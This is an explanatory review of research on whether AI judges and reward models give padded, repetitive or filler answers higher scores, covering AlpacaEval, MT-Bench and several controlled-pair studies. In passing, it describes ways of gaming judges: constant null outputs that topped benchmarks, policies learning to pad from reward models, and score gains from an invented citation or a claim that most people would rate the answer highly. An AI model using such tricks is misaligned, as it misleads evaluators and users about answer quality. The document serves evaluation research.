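# Padding, repetition and filler as ways to raise scores from AI judges

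## How model judges score answers, and how to test whether padding fools them

A model judge is a language model that scores the answers of other language models. Developers turned to model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. In a test for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, a thousand comparisons by human raters took about ten hours and cost $300, while GPT-4 made a thousand in 24 minutes for less than $14. Model judges now produce the scores on several well-known leaderboards and supply training signals for new models.

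Padding is text that adds no new relevant information to an answer. If a judge gives padded answers higher scores, a leaderboard built on that judge will rank wordy models too high, and a model trained on its scores will learn to pad. Testing a judge for this takes care, because longer answers often deserve higher scores.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge model receives a prompt containing the user's question, one or two answers, and instructions on what to look for and how to format its reply. The prompt may also include a reference answer that the benchmark's designers already know to be correct. The judge returns a verdict, often with a written explanation.

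*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge as a function. It takes the question joined to the answer under test, and optionally to a second answer from a fixed reference model, and returns a probability distribution over a set of permitted verdicts. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the verdicts are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they are the labels of the two answers, so the judge cannot declare a tie.

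*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual division of judging methods. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500 questions) use this method and report a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against the reference model. Pairwise verdicts depend partly on which answer comes first, so careful evaluators randomise the order or judge each pair in both orders.

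In single-answer judging, the judge grades each answer on its own. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, uses this method. Single-answer judging takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues point out that the judge may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

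Either method can include a reference answer, which matters most when answers are right or wrong. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. When a judge marks answers right or wrong, the natural measure of failure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct.

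A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the scores serve as the training signal for that model, called the policy. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It then gives any new answer a numerical score with no explanation. A prompted judge can fill the same role. Padding does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because a benchmark scores a finished model, while training repeatedly shifts the policy towards answers that score highly. Even a slight preference for extra words in the reward model can therefore lead the policy to pad its answers habitually.

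### Padding, repetition, filler and null outputs

Padding is either repetition or filler. Repetition restates what the answer already contains, in the same or other words. Filler is generic or irrelevant text, such as stock phrases, a restatement of the question, or facts about something else. A null output is more extreme. It is a response that neither depends on the question nor answers it.

| Version | Answer | Words |
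|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, and the crumb turns firm. | 12 |
| Repeated | Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, and the crumb turns firm. In other words, starch forms crystals again more quickly at low temperatures, which hardens the bread. | 28 |
| Filled | Great question! Many people wonder about this. Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, and the crumb turns firm. Bread is one of the oldest foods people make. | 28 |
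| Null output | Thank you for your question. The answer depends on several factors. | 11 |

The repeated answer and the filled answer are each more than twice as long as the plain one but add no further explanation about stale bread. The null output would fit almost any question, so we would expect it to lose every comparison. Zheng, Pang and colleagues assume that human annotators would give such outputs a win rate of zero, but constant outputs built to exploit the judge's prompt have topped automatic benchmarks.

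Whether a sentence adds information depends on the reader, so the boundary of padding is less sharp than it looks in the table. A reader who does not know the word "recrystallisation" may find the second sentence of the repeated answer useful. This is one reason tests for padding need to include human readers.

### Why a correlation with length settles little

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. People tend to drop that last condition when they measure the bias. Counting how often a judge picks the longer of two answers is easy, but the count shows a bias only if the longer answers were no better.

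People tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge's preference for them doesn't by itself show a bias toward length. AlpacaEval's table of annotators, now several model generations old, illustrates this. AlpacaEval collected about 2,500 human judgments, four for each of some 650 instructions, and ran various judges on the same pairs of answers. For each annotator, it computed the probability of preferring the longer answer, counting only pairs that differed by more than 30 characters. The probability was 0.68 for GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's own prompt and 0.64 for the human annotators. Other set-ups with GPT-4 ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, so the choice of prompt and procedure changed the figure by more than the gap between GPT-4 and people.

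The same table includes a rule that always picks the longest answer. It agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, while a single human annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. Perhaps the longer answers were better on the whole, in which case both the people and GPT-4 were right to favour them, or perhaps the people were also swayed by length. AlpacaEval leans towards the second explanation. It suggests that the 0.64 reflects a limitation of how the annotations were collected more than a true human preference, and notes that its 16 crowd-workers tended to favour length and lists over factual accuracy. The table can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the content of the answers was not held fixed.

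*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, starts from the observation that longer answers often contain more information. It splits the win rate into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and does depend on length. On this account, much of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for information, which most users would want a judge to have.

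Deliberately changing the length of answers is a better test of whether padding fools a judge, but it is still inconclusive. AlpacaEval's makers told the benchmark's baseline model to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 50% to 64%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while still providing the necessary information, its win rate fell to 23%. These results show that a developer can climb the leaderboard by asking for longer answers, but not that the judge rewarded empty words, since a model asked for more detail presumably supplies some.

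*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge's preference would have been if both answers had the same length. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the difference in length and other features, then recomputes the verdicts with the length difference removed. The length-controlled win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous models, and asking for longer answers changes it much less. This correction is sensible for a leaderboard, but it removes whatever goes along with length, including credit that a longer answer earned by being more thorough, so it cannot show how much of the original preference was a mistake.

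A near-zero correlation between length and verdict is no more conclusive than a high one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and computed the correlation between the length difference and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity bias is now a small concern under standard pairwise prompts, but they warn against generalising beyond the one prompt and one measure they used. Two of their judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, had correlations of 0.0025 and 0.0011. Yet Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that both strongly favoured the longer answer in pairs built so that it had no new facts, with bias scores of +0.40 and +0.44 on a scale from −1 to +1.

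The two studies used different data and prompts, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A correlation over natural answers pools pairs where the longer answer is more complete, pairs where it is padded, and pairs where it rambles and introduces an error. A judge could reward padding in some of these pairs and still show no overall trend. The near-zero correlations are also a little odd, because if longer answers tend to be more complete, a judge that scores content should favour them at least slightly.

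### Holding the content fixed

Researchers can test whether padding raises a judge's scores by controlling the content directly. They take an answer, add words that carry no information, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions, called a content-matched pair. Because both versions have the same content, any systematic difference in score must come from the added words.

How to read the result depends on the kind of judging. A pairwise judge should call a tie. Soumik expresses departures from this as a signed score:

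*b* = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

A judge that picks the longer answer in 25 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and declares 15 ties has a *b* of +0.30. With only 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.2, so scores close to zero should be interpreted cautiously. A judge that cannot declare ties, as on AlpacaEval 2.0, should split its choices evenly between longer and shorter answers over many pairs. A single-answer judge or a reward model should give both versions about the same score, and a judge that checks correctness should still reject a wrong answer after padding is added.

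The order of the answers also matters, because a judge that favours the first answer will seem to favour padding if the padded version always comes first. It also helps to check that the judge can declare a tie. Before drawing conclusions from their test with repeated lists, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave their judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always returned a tie.

For the test to show verbosity bias and not something else, it has to meet three requirements.

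**Researchers need to check that the padding added no content.** They usually have a language model write the longer version. The prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is typical in asking for added sentences that are relevant to the topic but semantically redundant, with no new information and no change of style. But models don't always follow instructions. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers, from an average of 64 words to 178, and 16 of the expansions came out shorter than the originals. To correct for this, Soumik counted tokens and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. A token count can't detect new content, though, and a model that fails to lengthen an answer could also add a new example or a helpful clarification. The expansions were also supposed to "add detail and elaboration" without new facts, which is hard for any writer. Researchers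 therefore have to compare the claims in the two versions of each pair.

**The test needs a control in which the longer answer is better.** Without one, a judge that calls everything a tie would pass, and so would a judge that cannot tell a thorough answer from a thin one. Soumik's control pairs each of 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The judge should choose the longer version. The two sets of pairs have to be read together, because a judge that responds only to length and a judge that responds only to content will both do well on the control. The first three rows of this table follow Soumik's reasoning, and the last extends it to a judge that favors short answers.

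| What the judge responds to | Bias score *b* on padded pairs | Share of truncated pairs in which it picks the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Positive | Near 1 |
| Content | Zero or negative | Near 1 |
| Neither | Zero | About 0.5 |
| Brevity alone | Negative | Near 0 |

Cutting an answer off is a crude way to make it worse. The shortened copy loses more than half its text and may look unfinished, so a judge can pass this control and still fail to detect that a long answer lacks one important point.

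**Human readers should compare the same pairs of answers as the judge, to provide a baseline.** People may like some kinds of padding too, since a restatement can help a reader and a polite opening may please one. If they choose the padded version as often as the judge does, either the padding was useful or they share the judge's bias, and the experimenter needs to know that before blaming the judge. A judge meant to predict how users will vote should reproduce their taste for length, but a judge meant to measure the quality of an answer should not.

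Few human baselines exist, and those that do are small. Soumik collected one for a related question, whether model judges prefer answers formatted with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Two annotators looked at 30 pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This comparison measures the gap between model judges and people, though with only two annotators. The padded pairs have no human baseline.

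*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, instead takes pairs of answers that people rated as ties and checks which one the judge picks. All the models preferred the longer answer by a statistically significant margin. This design compares the judges directly with people and needs no artificial padding, but it doesn't match the content of the answers. People can rate two answers as equally good even when they contain different things, so the judges may have been rewarding extra material that the human raters did not care about.

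## The repeated-list test on MT-Bench

The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench included one of the first tests to hold content fixed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether AI judges would prefer an answer that stated everything in its list twice. Two of the three judges almost always did, but the test used only 23 answers, and there is some doubt about the cause.

### How the test worked

The researchers picked 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding new information. They then inserted the rephrased list before the original one, so five items became ten, and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Each judge compared the padded version with the original, and the researchers counted a failure whenever the judge called the padded version better.

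Here is an invented example, for the question "How do I stop my bicycle chain from rusting?"

| Item | Original answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry the chain after riding in the rain. | Wipe water off the chain when you get back from a wet ride. |
| 2 | Oil the chain every two weeks. | Put fresh lubricant on the chain once a fortnight. |
| 3 | Store the bicycle indoors. | Keep the bike inside when you are not riding it. |
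| 4 | | Dry the chain after riding in the rain. |
| 5 | | Oil the chain every two weeks. |
| 6 | | Store the bicycle indoors. |

The padded answer presents three pieces of advice as six. The reader has to work out that the second half repeats the first, so a good judge should call a tie or prefer the original.

The study's default prompt for pairwise judging instructed the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. It also listed "depth" and "level of detail" among the qualities to consider, and a careless judge could mistake a repeated list for either.

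### The results, and what 23 answers can support

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported failure rates as percentages. The table adds the corresponding counts and an exact 95% binomial confidence interval for each rate.

| Judge | Failure rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% | 21 of 23 | 72% to 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% | 21 of 23 | 72% to 99% |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% | 2 of 23 | 1% to 28% |

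The lower end of the first interval is the true failure rate at which 21 or more failures in 23 trials would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 21 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The calculation treats the 23 answers as independent, so the interval may be too narrow if several of them answer the same question.

The sample is large enough to separate GPT-4 from the other two judges, since the intervals are far apart, but too small to estimate GPT-4's failure rate precisely. Two failures in 23 trials would be plausible whether repetition misled it 1% or 25% of the time. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 had identical scores but may not have been equally susceptible.

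The failure rate also counts ties and verdicts for the original answer equally as successes. GPT-4 did not prefer the padded answer in 21 cases. On the signed scale from the previous section, its bias score would be about +0.09 if all 21 were ties and −0.83 if all were verdicts for the original. A bias score of +0.09 would mean that GPT-4 ignores repetition, while −0.83 would mean that it penalises repetition heavily.

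### Why the judges preferred the longer list

The study includes one full example, an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology. The original answer lists two processes, transcription and translation. The padded version first lists "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", each with a reworded definition, and then gives the original two items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both chose the padded version.

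In its explanation, GPT-3.5 described the padded answer as more detailed and cited the rephrased definitions as a reason. Claude-v1 credited it with naming the person who coined the term "central dogma", although the same sentence appears in both answers. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the original. The labels should have made the repetition easy to spot, so if we take these explanations at face value, the two failures look more like a tendency to treat more items as more content than like subtle misjudgments.

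A judge's explanation is weak evidence of why it reached its verdict, though. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five open-weight judges by adding redundant but fluent text to one of two answers. In the baseline set-up, between 30% and 55% of the explanations used rhetoric that matched the padded answer's apparent advantage. The explanations also shifted on items where the verdict had not changed, so padding can affect a judge's explanation without deciding its verdict.

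### What the test leaves open

The biggest uncertainty is the order of the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues do not state which version the judges saw first, but in the printed example the padded one is Assistant A. The order matters because the same judges showed strong position bias in a separate experiment, where they compared two GPT-3.5 answers to each first-turn question in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%. If the padded version always came first, position alone could account for most of Claude-v1's failures and a good part of GPT-3.5's.

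In their later experiments, the researchers swapped the order of the two answers and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. If they did this here too, 21 failures out of 23 would be much stronger evidence that the judge prefers longer answers.

The check with identical answers does not rule out position bias. Claude-v1 always rated identical answers as ties but still favoured the first of two similar answers, and a padded answer is similar to its original.

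The study also reports no human votes on the padded answers to serve as a baseline. Its 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, voted on ordinary MT-Bench answers. People would probably notice repetition in a short list, but they might be less reliable with ten long items.

GPT-4 both wrote the rephrased lists and judged them. This could have helped its judging if its own rewording was easier for it to recognise. It could also have made its judging worse, because the researchers saw some signs that GPT-4 favours its own answers, although they had too little data to be sure.

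Finally, the test covers only one kind of repetition, a reworded list next to the original. It doesn't cover redundant prose or filler, and the three models it used as judges are now retired.

### Repetition with a newer judge

No one appears to have published a rerun of the repeated-list test on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), which appends repeated sentences to a good answer and asks a judge to compare the result with the original. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, that runs on a laptop. KC used ten answers in each of four languages, at two severity levels and in both orders, for 40 judgments per language.

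| Language | Judgments that favoured the padded answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 | 25.0% |

The English rate is close to GPT-4's in 2023, although the model is far smaller. But KC's padding was probably easier to see through, because it was short and copied sentences word for word, whereas Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reworded theirs. Read literally, KC's formula adds a single sentence at either severity level.

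The data are too thin to support KC's conclusion that the judge is significantly easier to fool in Hindi than in English. Even if the 40 judgments in each language were independent, the 95% intervals for the failure rate would run from 2% to 20% for English and from 13% to 41% for Hindi. The judgments are not independent, because each answer appears four times. The judge also made many mistakes unrelated to length. Across all five kinds of damage KC did to the answers, including cut sentences and altered numbers, it chose the damaged English version in 18.5% of the cases where it picked a winner. Some of its three English failures on padding may therefore be due to general unreliability.

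None of this covers the strongest current judges. Norman and colleagues included models from 2026 when they found near-zero length correlations on MT-Bench, but the answers had no deliberately added repetition. Later tests with content-matched pairs, such as Soumik's, mostly have a model expand the answer rather than repeat part of it.

### When a model lengthens its own answers

Asking a model to expand an answer is easier than building a repeated list, and it works on answers of any form. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on MT-Bench as a baseline for their own method of raising judges' scores. They gave a model its finished answer and a prompt designed to make it longer without necessarily improving its quality. A judge graded the original and lengthened answers separately, from 1 to 10. The scores below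 are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.10.

| Model that answered | Judge | Original | Lengthened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R+ | 7.29 | 7.31 | +0.02 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 7.83 | 7.86 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Command R+ | 8.06 | 7.89 | −0.17 |
| Command R7B | GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.36 | −0.22 |
| Command R7B | GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 5.61 | −0.79 |
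| Command R7B | Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 8.74 | −0.28 |

Lengthening the answers did not reliably raise their scores. The two gains are well within the variation between runs, and the other four scores fell. The result for GPT-3.5 is the most surprising, since a model of that name had preferred the repeated list 21 times out of 23. One possible reason is that the judge here graded each answer alone, without a shorter version to compare it with. Another is that the lengthened answers really were worse, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

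Lengthening appeared to work on second-turn questions, which usually ask the model to revise its first answer, though the overall averages don't show this. It raised Command R7B's score with the Command R+ judge from 6.99 to 7.29. But Alazraki and colleagues got the same 7.29 by adding an invented book citation to the answer, and 7.17 by adding a sentence claiming that most people would give it the top rating. These short additions raised the score about as much as a full expansion, so the amount of text probably did not cause the increase.

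The scores by question type suggest that lengthening an answer often changed other things about it too. With Command R+ as the judge, extraction was the only category in which all three models lost points, between 0.43 and 0.65. Extraction questions ask for specific items from a given text, so an expanded answer may no longer be what the user asked for. The other categories showed both gains and losses. Command R7B gained 0.45 points in mathematics and lost 0.42 in reasoning. In STEM and humanities, the original answers already scored between 8.8 and 8.9, and none of the manipulations in the study raised any model above 9.0, so padding could add almost nothing to those scores.

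The main difference between repeating a list and having a model lengthen an answer is that repetition leaves the original answer intact, so the added items can be checked against it one by one. A model that lengthens an answer writes a new text, which may add a useful explanation, introduce a mistake or break a format that the user specified. The change in score combines all of these with the effect of length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, has the same difficulty. Its longer variants are supposed to preserve the factual content but contain "additional explanation", which many readers would count as an improvement.

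A change in score also doesn't show whether the substance changed. Alazraki and colleagues' own method, which trains a second model to write instructions for the one that answers, raised Command R7B's mathematics score from 3.43 to 6.51. Yet across all three models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. The researchers suspect the judge was rewarding a tidier layout.

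In the study, sixteen annotators, who knew which manipulations to look for, marked individual answers as manipulated or not. They flagged 49% of the lengthened answers and 12% of the untouched ones. An automatic filter that flags improbable word sequences missed 91% of the lengthened answers, as one would expect when the padding is fluent. The study did not ask the annotators which version they would rather read.

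## Padded answers against plain ones in controlled pairs

In a controlled pair, the right verdict is known in advance, whereas it is uncertain when a model rewrites an answer to make it longer. Either the two answers have the same content and the judge should call a tie, or one contains an error and the judge should reject it at any length. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favours padding when the content is the same but mostly resists it when one answer contains an error, while GPT-4o does roughly the reverse.

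### When the right verdict is a tie

Soumik's 50 expansion pairs cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following, with ten questions each. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both answers in every pair, so a judge's bias toward one model's writing would not favor either answer. Five judges compared the answers between April and June 2025. They received a minimal prompt to give some reasoning and a verdict of A, B or tie.

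The table gives each judge's signed bias score *b*, which is positive if the judge favours the longer answer. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer in the 25 truncation pairs.

| Judge | Bias score *b* | Net choices for the longer answer, out of 50 | Widest 95% interval for *b* | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 | +0.19 to +0.69 | 0.88 |
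| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 | +0.15 to +0.65 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 | −0.03 to +0.51 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 | −0.32 to +0.24 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 | −0.40 to +0.16 | 1.00 |

The intervals are a rough calculation from the scores. If a judge picks a winner in a share *p* of the pairs, the standard error of *b* is √((*p* − *b*²)/50). The table uses *p* = 1, so any ties would make the intervals narrower.

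Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. The other two scores are consistent with no preference. Soumik says Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers, but this is based on a net difference of six pairs.

GPT-4o chose the complete answer in 24 of 25 truncation pairs, so it can tell complete answers from incomplete ones, and its score near zero must have another cause.

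The truncation pairs help to show whether the judges with positive scores respond only to length. The longer answer is about 2.8 times the length of the shorter one in the expansion pairs and 2.7 times in the truncation pairs, so a judge that looked only at length should choose it about equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose the longer answer in all 25 truncation pairs, but in at most 35 and 31 of the 50 expansion pairs, respectively. Soumik's conclusion that these judges favour length regardless of content is therefore too strong. Llama's results are less clear, as it chose the longer answer in 22 of 25 truncation pairs and at most 36 of 50 expansion pairs.

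The summary that opens the results section contradicts these scores. It describes verbosity bias as a preference for conciseness and cites a negative bias on the expansion pairs in all models, but three of the five are positive. The claim looks like a remnant of an earlier analysis that scored verdicts by the answer's position instead of its length. Soumik acknowledges elsewhere that this method distorted the original values.

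### Position, and what more elaborate prompts do

The order of the answers could also have distorted the scores. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 expansion pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36. It would also get every truncation pair right, because the complete answer always came first. Soumik found almost no position bias when the judges compared identical answers, but Claude-v1 passed the same check in 2023 and still favoured the first of two similar answers.

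A prompt that Soumik calls the combined strategy provides better evidence. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if its two verdicts disagree. The prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third prompt asks only for step-by-step reasoning, and the judge sees each pair in just one order.

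| Judge | *b*, minimal prompt | *b*, step-by-step reasoning | *b*, combined prompt in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The preference for longer answers persisted in Llama and both Gemini models when the answers swapped positions, so position is not the main cause. Truncation accuracy also stayed between 0.88 and 1.00 under every prompt.

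More surprisingly, careful prompting made the bias worse in four of the five judges. GPT-4o looked neutral under the minimal prompt but clearly favoured padded answers when it had to reason step by step. Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead a judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. A rubric that scores completeness and depth could easily have this effect.

Fewer ties may explain part of the change. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 called a tie in 24% of comparisons with the minimal prompt and in 4% with step-by-step reasoning. If it also called fewer ties on the expansion pairs, a slight preference that used to end in a tie would now count as a win for one of the answers.

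This creates a problem for anyone who chooses a judge's prompt by how often the judge agrees with people. The combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but both judges also became more favourable to padding. The human voters may have liked longer answers too, or the prompt may have improved the judges' verdicts in other ways that mattered more on ordinary answers.

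All of this assumes the added words were worthless, which is doubtful for some pairs. Ten of the 50 questions ask for creative writing, and it isn't clear what it means to triple the length of a very short story without adding content. Soumik also notes that padding written by Gemini 2.5 Flash may differ from what people write.

### When only the wrong answer gets longer

Padding an answer that contains an error avoids much of this difficulty. The extra words don't have to be worthless, as long as the answer is still wrong and the judge can still detect the error.

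Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs this way from questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a copy of a correct answer with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. A separate call to GPT-4o rated how hard the error was to spot, and errors that were too obvious were rewritten up to three times. GPT-4o then expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length and left the correct one unchanged.

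Here is an invented example for the question "Why does ice float on water?"

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. |
| Flawed | Water contracts as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. |
| Flawed and padded | Water contracts as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. In other words, the solid has a lower density than the liquid around it. This lower density keeps the ice at the surface. |

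Seven judges each had to write a short rationale and then choose the better answer overall, with no ties allowed. Li and colleagues define length robustness as the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer over both the plain flawed answer and the padded one.

This "both correct" rule counts ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by padding. A judge that misses the error in the plain pair fails the question whatever it does with the padded one. Li and colleagues chose the rule because a judge that is reliably wrong is no more useful than an erratic one. The score alone doesn't show how much harm the padding did, so the table also gives accuracy on plain pairs and the share of verdicts that changed in either direction when the flawed answer got longer.

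| Judge | Full set: correct on plain pairs | Full set: length robustness | Full set: verdict changed | Hard set: correct on plain pairs | Hard set: length robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 51.0% | 41.4% | 29% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 62.0% | 33.3% | 49% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 62% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 82.0% | 15.9% | 73% | 66.4% |
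| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 85.3% | 12.9% | 74% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 85.5% | 12.2% | 81% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 92.9% | 5.9% | 86% | 84.7% |

The figures for plain pairs are averages of the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for the four kinds of error, weighted by the number of questions. The comparison is approximate because these figures combine results from both answer orders, while the robustness scores have one entry per question.

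Ordinary mistakes can't account for the low scores. GPT-4o failed the "both correct" rule on 38% of the full set but got only about 8% of the plain pairs wrong, so most of the remaining 30 points must come from padding. The same is true of Llama and GPT-4o-mini. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on only about 6% of questions.

The hard-set scores need more caution because the set contains the 245 questions on which at least one of the seven judges chose the wrong answer before any padding. Selecting questions this way itself lowers the scores. GPT-4o scored 20.4%, but it was right on only about half of these pairs before padding.

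Padding still seems to have hurt accuracy more on the hard set, at least for the weaker judges. GPT-4o lost about a third of its correct verdicts on the full set and well over half on the hard set. Llama lost about 30% and then nearly half. The Gemini and Claude judges show no clear pattern. This suggests that a judge relies on length when it has trouble detecting the error, and that the stronger judges usually detect it.

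### What padding the wrong answer can miss

A test that pads only the wrong answer can detect a preference for length but not a dislike of it, because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get every padded pair right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct in 97% of its judgments across plain, padded and stylistically polished pairs, and in 95% on plain pairs alone, so the altered versions were no harder for it and perhaps a little easier. It may have penalized the flawed answer for its padding, or the extra sentences may have made the error easier to see. A matching set with the correct answer padded would help to distinguish these explanations.

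A judge may also change its verdict because the extra text makes an error harder to find, not because it prefers longer answers. Both causes harm a benchmark equally, but they need different remedies. Telling the judge to ignore length might reduce a preference for long answers without helping it find errors.

Li and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what kind of padding they used. They describe it as irrelevant content that doesn't contradict the answer. But in the prompt they print, which they used to pad a second benchmark in the same style, they ask for redundant phrasing, examples that restate existing points and elaboration of claims already made. That is mostly repetition, so the results may not apply to off-topic filler.

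The percentages may also be specific to GPT-4o's writing. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, and the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 17.8 points, although GPT-4o rated the new errors as about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed mostly the same. The replication did not include padded pairs, so the length effect could be much larger or smaller with another writer.

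Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padded answers in the expansion pairs but mostly did not here. This makes sense if length works as a tie-breaker, which would matter between equivalent answers but less when one contains a planted error. Gemini was also much better than GPT-4o at finding the errors on the hard set.

GPT-4o's neutral score on the expansion pairs disappeared when Soumik prompted it for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt in the newer study calls for a rationale before the verdict, lists completeness as a virtue and allows no tie, any of which could have favoured the padded answer.

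### A larger gap in quality

If length matters most when it is hard to tell which answer is better, padding should have little effect on pairs with an obvious winner. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. Its framework, CALM, alters an answer or a judge's instructions in ways that should not affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict changes.

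The verbosity test used 500 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each, one fairly good and one with complete reasoning but lower overall quality. GPT-4o then lengthened an answer, with instructions to stay within the original's scope. In the printed example, the longer version of a short vector calculation adds chatty asides, including a reminder that a negative times a negative is positive.

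Ye and colleagues report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an answer was lengthened, and a consistency rate, the share that stayed the same when the judge repeated the comparison. The consistency rate matters because the judges ran with some randomness, so their verdicts could change without any padding.

| Judge | Unchanged after lengthening | Unchanged on a plain repeat | Difference |
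|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 points |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 points |

Every judge changed some verdicts when an answer was lengthened, more than random variation explains. But the robustness rate counts changes in either direction, so these figures don't measure a preference for longer answers. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues found that verdicts became less stable as answers grew longer without getting better. Some judges chose the very wordy answers less often, while others chose them more often.

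Padding changed only about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts in this test, compared with a third in the test with planted errors. The prompts and the amount of padding differed, and the model called GPT-4o may have changed too. Still, the difference in quality between the answers is a likely reason, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote one answer here to be worse overall, while Li and colleagues took care to make their errors subtle.

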